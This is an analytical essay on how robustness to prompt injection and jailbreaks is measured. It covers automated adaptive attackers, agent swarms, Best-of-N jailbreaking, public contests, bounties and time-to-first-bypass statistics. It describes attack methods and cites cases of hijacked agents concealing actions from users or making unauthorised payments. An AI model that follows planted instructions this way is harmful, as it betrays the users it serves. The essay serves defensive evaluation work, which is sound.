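He and his colleagues think the larger collection contained many versions of a few techniques. Once a program finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by repeating it. Both programs have features that encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reported that the program met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

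To check their explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to sort the successful injections by technique. They measured how well the techniques found so far accounted for a set of attacks that neither program had produced. For both programs, this measure stopped improving early, while the number of successful injections kept growing. That supports the explanation, but Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that the researchers have not compared the model's grading with human judgement.

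A report of 7,132 successful attacks gives little idea of how many weaknesses the testers found. The number of distinct techniques would be more informative if the report explained how the testers told them apart. The share of tasks the attacks broke is also useful. PISmith's 68.75% shows that its techniques, however few, worked on a wide range of tasks.

The difference between the two copies is much less certain than the percentages make it look. With 40 tasks, 47.5% and 27.5% mean 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If the copies were equally vulnerable, a gap of eight or more tasks in either direction would appear about one time in ten. In three similar comparisons, using another model or another training method, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked on more tasks in two (11 against 10, and 8 against 6) and on fewer in one (5 against 6).

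Results for each task would give a clearer answer, because both copies faced the same 40 tasks. If the 11 tasks one copy failed were all among the 19 the other failed, the second copy would have done worse on every task where their results differed, and chance would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If the copies had no failed tasks in common, chance would produce a gap this large about 20% of the time.

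The percentages are also a poor guide to how often such agents fail in general. Help Net Security notes that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results give good reason to doubt that the larger collection protected the model better, but they are not enough to show that it protected the model worse.

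## How success rates grow with automated attack effort

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr and colleagues in October 2025, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and raised the success rate above 90% for most of the twelve. Some later summaries, including the one by Kurakin and colleagues, leave out the word "most", which gives the impression that both results applied to all twelve defences.

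The results differed because the attacks had changed, not because the defences had become weaker. Earlier tests had mostly used static attacks, whose text is fixed in advance, while Nasr and colleagues used adaptive ones. Real attackers can adapt too, because once a developer has released a defence, they can study it for as long as they like.

### From replayed text to revised text

Replaying fixed attack text takes the least effort. A program inserts each attack, runs the target system and records the result. Anyone can repeat the test on another system, and it shows whether known attacks still work. But Kurakin and colleagues report that fixed prompt injections had stopped working on new leading models by mid-2025, so a low success rate on such a test is now weak evidence about a new model's security.

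Random variation takes slightly more effort. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, a program makes random changes to a forbidden request, such as altering capital letters, and sends one version after another until a judge accepts an answer. It doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones. Hughes and colleagues introduced the method in December 2024 and reported that, with up to 10,000 versions of each request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models.

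A more capable attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo. In the first, one model writes several injections, another scores how close each came to hijacking the agent, and the program develops all but the weak ones. The second method needs access to the target model's internals. It calculates which small changes to the text would make the desired response more likely, and keeps the best. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the first method succeeded 45.2% of the time and the second 24.1%.

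He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model with several defences. Averaged across the defences, the most successful fixed attack on each had a success rate of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack had a rate of 41.8%. The difference probably overstates the effect of adaptation, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable. Fixed attacks would probably also have done better on those 40 cases.

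### Rewriting real injections up to 64 times

BrowseSafe-Adapt, the attack program in *BrowseSafe++*, starts with one fixed injection for each task and rewrites the injection when it fails. Researchers at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, developed the program with colleagues at Purdue and Rutgers universities. They tested it on 1,024 tasks against agents built on seven models.

The program first runs the agent on a web page containing the original injection, usually one found on a real website. A checker compares the result with a predefined goal. If the attack failed, one model works out why and another writes a new version. The second model may change the wording, formatting or position of the injection, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The program resets the agent's environment before every attempt. It also sorts its failures by strategy so that it can try neglected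 approaches instead of repeatedly refining one. Sometimes it restarts from the original injection. It stops after a success or 64 attempts.

The attacker had two main kinds of goal. An answer goal requires the agent to give the user the answer the attacker wants, and a state goal requires it to change something in an application, such as a file or a message. The last three columns give success rates within 64 attempts, rounded to one decimal place.

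| Target model | Original injection, one attempt | All goals | Answer goals | State goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
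| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The fixed injections would have been a poor basis for choosing a model. Of the seven models, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant to the rewritten attacks and Kimi K2 the least, yet Kimi K2 looked safer than Sonnet 5 against the fixed injections.

Some of the increase could come from making 64 attempts instead of one. The formula for success within k attempts puts an upper limit on the effect of repetition. For GPT-5.5, 64 independent attempts at a 0.49% success rate would reach at most about 27% of goals. The program reached 65%, so rewriting must have helped a good deal. For Sonnet 5, the same limit is 73%, well above the measured 31%. Repetition alone probably would not have come close to 73%, because some goals are much harder than others, but the published figures do not show how much rewriting added for this model. Running the original injections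 64 times each would have measured the effect of repetition alone.

Sonnet 5 gave the attacker's answer in 41% of the tasks with answer goals, but made the attacker's change in only 8% of those with state goals. The unrounded percentages are consistent with about 700 answer goals and 291 state goals, so the overall rates mostly describe manipulated answers. For a company whose agent can send payments, the last column is the most relevant. A manipulated answer can also do harm, for instance by sending someone to a fraudulent support line.

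Some of the original injections were also easier to improve than others. The program succeeded on 284 tasks against all seven models and on only 314 in total against Sonnet 5, so about nine in ten of Sonnet 5's failures were on tasks where every other model failed too. Something about those tasks, such as an easily met goal, may make them vulnerable whichever model runs the agent.

Perplexity also tested its own detector, which checks each page before the agent reads it. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the agent, the detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. Once the attacking program could rewrite the injections, it succeeded on 60.35% of tasks within eight attempts and 84.18% within 64, compared with 78.91% and 93.55% without the detector. A test with only fixed attacks would therefore have made the detector look much more effective than it was. The detector also lowered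 the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 97.85% to 91.21%. These unfavorable results are more believable because Perplexity has a commercial interest in the detector looking good.

Users might not notice these attacks, because the agent also finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 attacks that changed an application's state despite the detector.

### Sixteen cooperating attackers

Kurakin and colleagues used still more effort, attacking with a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a description of one strategy, but its agents may depart from it. An agent writes an injection, tests it on the target, and receives a score and a record of the target's behaviour. It can also read a ranking of the best injections so far and exchange notes with other agents on a shared board. Each agent has 20 tries in each of the 100 scenarios, so the swarm can query the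 target up to 320 times per scenario.

The success rates given earlier for successive Gemini models counted only the first 150 queries. With the full 320, the swarm succeeded in 99 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 94 against 3.7 Flash, 90 against 3.8 Flash and 34 against Gemini 4 Argon. Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries but only 66% at 320. The improvement from 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash also looks smaller with the larger budget, since successful attacks fell from 97 to 66 at 150 queries but only from 99 to 90 at 320. Three recent open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in just one scenario.

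Against Argon, the swarm broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and another 21 in the remaining 170. If the chance of success per query had stayed constant, the formula would predict at most 26 broken scenarios in total, but the swarm broke 34. With 100 scenarios, luck may explain part of the difference, but the difference is consistent with the swarm learning as it went. Kurakin and colleagues observed that when Argon was also the attacking model, its agents checked the ranking more often after they had tried the prepared strategies, and converged on promising ideas sooner than weaker models did.

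The table shows results from several variations of the test, converted to attack success rates. All rows after the first use a budget of 150 queries.

| Change to the test | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Budget rises from 150 to 320 queries | 66% to 90% | 13% to 34% |
| Argon replaces 3.8 Flash as the attacking model | 27% to 66% | 0% to 13% |
| The attacker, 3.8 Flash, can read the target's reasoning | 27% to 39% | 0% to 8% |
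| The attacker, Argon, starts with no strategies but can save what works for later scenarios | 65% to 95% | Not reported |

In the last row, the attacker can carry lessons from one scenario to the next, so the scenarios are not independent trials. Shuffling them might change the result, and testing only ten might miss most of the improvement. For most experiments, the researchers built the collection of strategies beforehand through repeated runs against an older Gemini model, then froze it. The 320 queries do not include those runs.

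Other choices also affect the rate, although the researchers didn't measure each one separately. They turned off the safeguards outside the model, which probably made attacks easier. Harmless goals probably had the same effect, because a model might refuse to steal a password but agree to log someone's blood pressure. The swarm also got partial credit for near misses, such as when the target called the right tool with the wrong details. This feedback showed when an attack was getting close, which an outsider would often have to work out alone.

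On the other hand, the attacker's goal had nothing to do with the user's task, and such goals can be harder to achieve than small changes to the task. The attacker was also limited to planting text in one place. The 34% therefore measures how well Argon separates its user's instructions from a stranger's under these conditions, and the rate for a particular product could be higher or lower.

A smaller test also included Google's external safeguards. Kurakin and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service. The attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (7.5%) within 25 queries, compared with Argon's 97% success rate against the same model in the main test. The attacker, tasks and budget also differed between the tests, so this comparison does not show how much the safeguards helped. An existing adaptive attack succeeded in only two of the 80 scenarios,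 so testing with that attack alone would have made the system look more secure.

### What a failed search leaves open

When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, the swarm found no successful injection against Argon in 100 scenarios with 150 queries each, or about 15,000 attempts. (A separate table in the report lists Argon's resistance to this attacker as 99.1%, so it may have found one in another run.) When Argon attacked itself with the same budget, it succeeded in 13 scenarios. The earlier failures were therefore weak evidence of robustness, because working injections existed that the weaker attacker had not found.

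A failed search supports a claim only about one attacker, with one method and one budget. The rule of three can put an upper bound on how often that attacker would succeed in similar scenarios, but the bound does not cover a better attacker. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, the method with access to the target's internals had more information than the rewriting method, yet succeeded about half as often. Many of its failures must therefore have come from the search, which the researchers describe as unstable at reasonable computing budgets, rather than from the target's strength. They also found that models used as attackers sometimes refuse to write injections if they have safety training, and a tester who counted those refusals as failed attacks would be measuring the attacker's safeguards instead of the target's resistance.

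Even a strong search may miss a whole type of attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but it used its attempts on other techniques.

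AutoPI, the attack program that Damianakis and Psounis built, tries 132 ways of constructing an injection and then revises the ones that fail. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model they tested, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios with up to 529 attempts on each, while a single fixed injection had already broken 4. A second search strategy, which only revised that fixed injection, also broke 6. Together the two searches broke 7, so each missed one that the other broke. The small gain from hundreds of attempts is encouraging evidence about Haiku 5.5. But a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.6-35B, wrote all of AutoPI's injections, and the swarm results suggest that a stronger model might have broken more scenarios.

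In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma, an open Google model, to behave as though planted instructions were absent. The attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the share of users' tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. A filter in the same comparison lowered the attack success rate to 16.1%, but the agent then completed only 42.9% of tasks.

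Dhouib and colleagues describe their method as one layer of protection that should not replace measures such as access controls and sandboxing. Their threat model covers only static attacks, whose texts are chosen without reference to the defended model. The 1.0% is therefore good evidence that the training works against static attacks, but almost no evidence about an attacker who adapts to it. In the comparison by He and colleagues, adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50% against three of the strongest defences against static attacks.

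### Extending the curve

Testing thousands of attempts is expensive, so researchers try to predict the results from fewer. For Best-of-N jailbreaking, Hughes and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted their data well. If S is the share of goals reached within N attempts, the curve is:

**−ln(S) = a × N^(−b)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. The left side is zero when every goal has been reached. According to the formula, the left side shrinks by the same factor every time the number of attempts doubles.

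The results for Perplexity's detector provide a test of this formula on a different kind of attack. BrowseSafe-Adapt succeeded on 60.35% of tasks within 8 attempts and 69.63% within 16, so the left side of the formula fell from 0.505 to 0.362. Doubling the attempts therefore reduced it to about 72% of its previous value. Two more doublings at the same pace would bring it to 0.186 at 64 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of 83%, close to the measured 84.18%.

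The same curve fails badly in the other direction, predicting that 25% of attacks would succeed on the first attempt, when only 1.37% did. This is because the program replays the original injection on its first attempt and starts rewriting it on the second. A curve describes only the process that produced its data, so if an attacker switches to a better model or learns a new technique after 64 attempts, the earlier results may be of little use for predicting later ones.

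Predictions can also be wrong because the formula assumes that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually reach every goal, and some goals may be impossible. Damianakis and Psounis estimated the ceiling on attack success for one model by giving it the attacker's task directly, as if the user had asked for it, up to 50 times. An agent that can't complete a task for its user probably can't complete it for an attacker either. Predictions are also unreliable when success rates are very low. AutoPI's hundreds of extra attempts on Haiku 5.5 added two successes, which many different curves would fit equally well. If a judge wrongly counts failed attacks as successes, a curve fitted to its results will also predict more of these errors.

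*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper by Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, estimates risks that a developer could miss by testing a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to people who send billions. For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour, which can be far too small for the behaviour to appear in an ordinary test. The highest probability in the sample tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually dangerous query. The researchers extended this trend to predict risks for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

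A developer could use this method to estimate how often a rare failure will occur across a large population of ordinary users, if their queries resemble those in the test. The method is less suited to attackers, who deliberately look for queries unlike the ones the developer has tried. The developer would still need an adaptive test to learn what a determined attacker could do.

### Whether attackers can make hundreds of attempts

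Providers limit how many requests an account can make, watch for abuse and close accounts, so one could object that no real attacker gets 320 free tries with a score after each one. Damianakis and Psounis partly agree, noting that a real attacker rarely knows the details of the target system and that every failed attempt is another chance to be caught.

The objection is strongest for brute-force jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user, and someone who sends 10,000 scrambled versions of a request for a weapon recipe is easy to spot. A provider could close the account long before they finished, although the attacker might open others.

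Detecting repeated attempts offers less protection against prompt injection, because attackers can practise on their own accounts, as in the attack on Manus. The victim then sees one attempt even if the attacker needed 300. Practising on a free open model would avoid the provider's monitoring, but the resulting injections may not work on the target model. Hofer and colleagues found that injections developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An attacker who wants to hijack a leading commercial model may therefore have to practise on that model, where the provider could notice.

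Not knowing the victim's task may do little to hinder an attacker. Hofer and colleagues also developed injections meant to work across many tasks, and these remained effective on tasks not used to develop them.

If an agent is built on an open model, an attacker can develop attacks unobserved by running a copy of the model on their own computers, with no rate limit and no account to lose. They can then use an attack that works against a company that runs the same model. The three open models in the swarm study were also among the easiest targets.

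Many attacks don't need hundreds of attempts. BrowseSafe-Adapt succeeded on 79% of tasks against the unprotected Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite within eight attempts, so a limit of 50 attempts per account would have stopped few of those attacks. But against Argon, more than half of the successes came after the 150th query, and a provider that could reliably stop an attacker by then would have prevented them.

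Computing time also limits some attackers more than others. AutoPI used about 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time per attempt against Qwen3.6-35B, so 529 attempts took roughly five minutes. One competing program used about 14.5 seconds per attempt, including its training. Another needed an estimated 78 hours or more to train, but then broke 42.6% of scenarios on its first attempt. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how much computing an attack requires, and limiting attempts does little against an attacker who has done most of the computing beforehand.

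Leading commercial models are more expensive to attack. Damianakis and Psounis did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 because running four attack programs for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget. A criminal with one valuable target would spend much less, because they would need to break only one scenario rather than measure a success rate across 97.

A developer can estimate which attempt counts are relevant to their service by running an adaptive attacker against it, with monitoring on, and recording how many attempts each account makes before the service blocks it. If the typical number is 20, the success rate within 20 attempts applies to an attacker with one account, and the rate within 200 applies to an attacker who can open ten accounts and carry over what they learn from one to the next.

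## Contests, bounties and timed expert testing

Contest organisers set most of the conditions in advance, whereas someone who posts a screenshot of a jailbreak has chosen the target, the goal and when to stop. The organisers give every entrant the same goals, information and rules for success, and they log failed attempts. This produces thousands of small demonstrations, along with a count of failures and a record of the effort in attempts, people or hours.

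### Two contests against agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and entrants had to get it to reveal another patient's record. Entrants could message the agent directly or, in some scenarios, plant instructions in data it read. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and experts from the British and American governments' AI institutes handled appeals.

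The second contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), allowed only planted instructions. Entrants controlled one passage of text, such as a product review or a code comment. They saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. In most scenarios the agent also had to hide what it had done. In one, it had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave the email out of its summary for the user.

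| | 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

The last row gives successes divided by attempts. The 2025 paper instead divides by user sessions, which gives 12.7% overall and 27.1% for planted instructions. Much of the apparent improvement from that 27.1% to the later contest's 3.2% could come from the change of denominator.

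The later contest also had a stricter definition of success. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the other criteria, such as concealment, so its published rate is 8.5%. An attack that doesn't meet those criteria can still harm the user, for example by making them miss a contract deadline. However, the organisers asked vendors to turn off their filters, and real attackers rarely see the user's conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen.

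Anthropic proposed and helped design the second contest, in which its Claude models did best. Entrants are unlikely to have favoured Claude, because the organisers hid the models' names and gave each entrant a different set of aliases.

### Low rates, but every model broken

Entrants broke every model in both contests. In 2025 they got every model to show every target behaviour at least once. In the later contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

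These findings are compatible because the contests involved so many attempts. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000, and a 0.5% attack success rate over that many attempts gives about 60 successes. A model would need an attack success rate of no more than about 1 in 4,000 to have even a 5% chance of withstanding 12,000 independent attempts. Every model was broken at least once, but a model ten times as resistant as Opus 4.5 probably would have been too.

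The share of scenarios broken separates the models better. Entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them (35%). If the attempts on Opus 4.5 had been spread evenly, at about 324 per scenario, and each had a 0.5% chance of success, entrants would have broken it in about 80% of the scenarios. The actual 35% suggests that Opus 4.5 was much more vulnerable in a few scenarios than in the rest, although entrants may also have concentrated their attempts on those few.

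### Old attacks on newer models

Most of these models are now out of date. A developer can replay the successful attacks on new models instead of holding a contest for each release. Kurakin and colleagues report that, by autumn 2026, attacks from the later contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They describe human red teaming on that platform as close to saturation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 similarly reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

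That is real progress against known attacks, but the entrants wrote those attacks for other models and never saw how the new ones responded. Kurakin and colleagues built an automated swarm that could revise its attacks, and it succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios. The swarm also had different goals and a much larger budget, so the difference in success rates does not isolate the effect of revision.

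The mix of attacks in the collection also matters. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. They took up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, so most of the collection came from attacks on models that entrants broke in many scenarios. Only 44 of the attacks had originally broken Opus 4.5, but these were by far the most dangerous, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks that had originally broken Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A new model could be broken by half of the 44 strongest attacks and still have a success rate of just 0.8% on the whole collection, if it resisted all the others. Developers should therefore report results for the strongest attacks separately.

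A model that took part in the contest is also at a disadvantage, since some attacks were included because they worked on it. Of the attacks in the collection, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which did not take part, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did. The disadvantage explains only a little of this gap, because even if all 344 attacks that entrants had found on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked again, about 37% of the others must also have worked on it.

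Gray Swan also shared attack data with developers to help them make their models more robust, so a new model's low score may partly reflect training on these attacks.

### Bounties on safeguards

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report, so the definition of a qualifying flaw affects what they look for. In 2025, Anthropic ran one on an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters based on a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak that could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. People have little reason to report a narrow bypass to a programme that pays only for universal ones, so a count of zero would not mean that nobody got past the filters.

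Several groups tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The table gives the results reported in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Two of the groups applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for specific tasks |
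| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreak techniques, one message each | No harmful answer |
| 10a Labs, on Opus 4.8 | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs, on Opus 4.8 with earlier safeguards | Five days | An exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two days | A jailbreak for single requests, then for several steps of an attack |

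The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, obtained its first result in only a few hours but never got Fable 5 to carry out a long attack from start to finish. Anthropic concluded that breaking these safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible, which fits the table reasonably well.

0DIN, which runs its own bounty programme, claims in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that it knew of 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 before the one that led to the model's suspension became public. This is compatible with Anthropic's count of no universal jailbreaks, because all 11 could be narrow. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That would be true even if testers had found many less serious ones, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier claim.

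### What 1,000 hours without a find can show

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per 1,000 hours, and each find is independent of the others. The probability of finding none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. This drops to 5% when r is about 3, as in the rule of three. The public bounty on Fable 5 is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours. At the highest of these rates, attackers who spent 10,000 hours on the model after its release would find around 30 on average.

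Even that limit depends on treating every hour as equal, which is unrealistic because some bypasses take many hours of connected work. If a bypass takes a skilled person 40 hours, 100 people who each spend ten hours will not find it, despite spending 1,000 hours in total. The public bounty averaged 100 attempts an hour, so much of the effort probably went into quick variations or scripts. Trajectory Labs, by contrast, refined its approach for five days to reach its Firefox exploit.

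The success rate can also change during a search. In the later Gray Swan contest, successes against most models accumulated at a fairly steady pace. But against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, they began to come faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because entrants were reusing an effective strategy they had found. A contest that ended after 4,000 attempts would not have shown this increase. The rate can also fall once people have tried the obvious ideas.

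Bounty hunters are also less likely, on average, to find a jailbreak in an hour of testing than professionals are. The limit of 3 per 1,000 hours applies at best to further testing by similar people using similar methods, and it cannot rule out a universal jailbreak that a specialist team would find in a week.

### Time to first bypass

Expert teams often report time to first bypass, which is the working time between getting access to a system and first reaching a stated goal. This measure is appealing because it indicates how much effort an attack takes. A safeguard that takes an expert three weeks to defeat will deter more attackers than one that takes an afternoon.

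The time needed to break a safeguard depends heavily on the goal. For Fable 5, the institute took a few hours to get answers to single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws, and about two days to get the model to carry out several harmful steps with tools. It did not achieve a complete long attack during the test, so that time is known only to be longer than the test. Comparisons have to include unsuccessful tests like this one. If ten teams test a safeguard and only the two fastest succeed, averaging just those two times makes the safeguard look far weaker than it is.

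The time one team takes to break a system is also a very imprecise estimate of the average time such teams would need. If a team succeeds after five hours, and the chance of success is the same in every hour, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 1.4 hours to nearly 200. Testing with several teams working separately would narrow this range, but developers seldom arrange that before a release.

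Some of the time testers take to break a safeguard has little to do with the safeguard itself. While testing Fable 5, the institute had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks in a short testing period, and it will not have to repeat all that work for the next model. In a statement quoted by SC Media, it said that its time and effort were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of Fable 5's safeguards. A team will also usually be faster than a stranger if the developer has exempted it from account bans, or if it can see which filter stopped a request.

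The institute's tests of OpenAI's models show why the result of each round matters as well as the time. Its experts found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. Because the list of requests was fixed, the claim that the jailbreak is universal can be checked, but only for those requests.

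The institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as developing exploits and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before the launch.

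Repeated success after repairs is stronger evidence than one quick success, because it suggests the repairs closed particular routes and left others open. It does not show that the released version is as easy to break as the first one tested. FAR.AI's later failure to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol may mean the safeguards had improved, or that the institute's methods were better than the public ones FAR.AI used.

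OpenAI also reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This figure cannot be compared with an expert's few hours, because computing time and skilled thought are different units, and OpenAI may have used the searches to find and close many easier routes first.

OpenAI argues that causing severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards cover the whole chain. This is a good argument when someone has obtained a single forbidden answer. It is less convincing when a jailbreak keeps working throughout a long task, as the institute's reportedly did, because that jailbreak has already got past several of the safeguards.

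### Skill, prizes, copies and stopping rules

A contest's success rate depends on who enters as well as on which models they attack. In the later Gray Swan contest, the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. If a few of those 50 had stayed away, or a thousand beginners had joined, the rates could have changed even with the same models.

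This also makes the published confidence intervals too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools such as email, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts, but thousands of attempts by one person with a favourite method are far from independent. Resampling by entrant instead of by attempt would give a more realistic range.

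Copying has a similar effect. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one changed word counted again. Their collection of successful attacks includes 63 near-identical versions of one template, all written by a single entrant. The template tells the agent that it is inside a simulation, and its versions worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The 63 successes amount to one discovery, though their spread across models points to a shared weakness.

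Prizes influence how entrants spend their time. The 2025 contest rewarded the total number of successes, speed and being first to break a target. Its prize money came to less than $3 per success, which favours reusing a template wherever it works. A $25,000 reward for one universal jailbreak favours long searches that usually produce nothing. The contest design will tend to give higher success rates than the single large reward, even against the same system.

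Timing can distort comparisons between models. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the 2025 contest, after entrants had spent weeks improving their attacks, and they warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. In the later contest, entrants also chose which attempts to submit for judging. They submitted about a quarter, and the published rate counts the rest as failures. If entrants overlooked some successes, the true rate is higher.

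A tester who stops at the first success will usually overstate an attack's success rate. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, and many testers each try it until it works, then report one success divided by their number of attempts. Some will succeed early and report 10% or 50%, and the average of their reports will be about 4.7%. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and completing them all, or by pooling their results and dividing total successes by total attempts.

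## From a test rate to harm in use

A company that knows how often attacks on its assistant succeed still doesn't know how much harm to expect. Most users may never meet an attack, and a successful one may cost its victim anything from a wrong answer to their savings. The expected harm over a given period is:

**Expected harm = uses × share of uses attacked × success rate × loss per success**

Suppose people run 10 million sessions a year with the invented email assistant, and one session in 100,000 contains an attack, for a total of 100 attacked sessions a year. If 5% of the attacks succeed, the company should expect five hijacks a year. If 0.1% succeed, it should expect 0.1 a year, or about one every ten years. At an average loss of $2,000 per hijack, the expected harm is $10,000 a year at the higher success rate and $200 a year at the lower one.

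| | Sessions attacked | Success rate | Expected hijacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5 |
| More resistant model | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| More resistant model, attacks 100 times as common | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

In the last row, a model that resists attacks 50 times as well suffers twice as many hijacks as the original.

An estimate of harm in use must be based on the success rate of the finished attacks that reach users. These may succeed much more often than the drafts an attacker discarded while practising.

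### The least known term

A company can count sessions in its logs, use tests to estimate how often attacks succeed, and limit the loss from each successful attack, for example by capping payments. It has much less evidence about what share of sessions are attacked, because users may not notice an attack, whether or not it succeeds.

The share also depends on the other terms, because attackers prefer profitable targets. Google expects prompt injections to become more common for this reason. Attackers used to consider them difficult, and even a hijacked system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents are now more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can use AI to automate their work. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection.

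An attack's success rate affects the incentive to attempt it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fake documentation page that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. The security company Zscaler tested its own agent on the page in a sandbox with 26 different models, and four of them (15%) made the payment. If real agents with access to money paid at the same rate, 1,000 visits would earn the scammer about $460. At a success rate of 0.1%, the scammer would earn $3, which may not cover the cost of the website.

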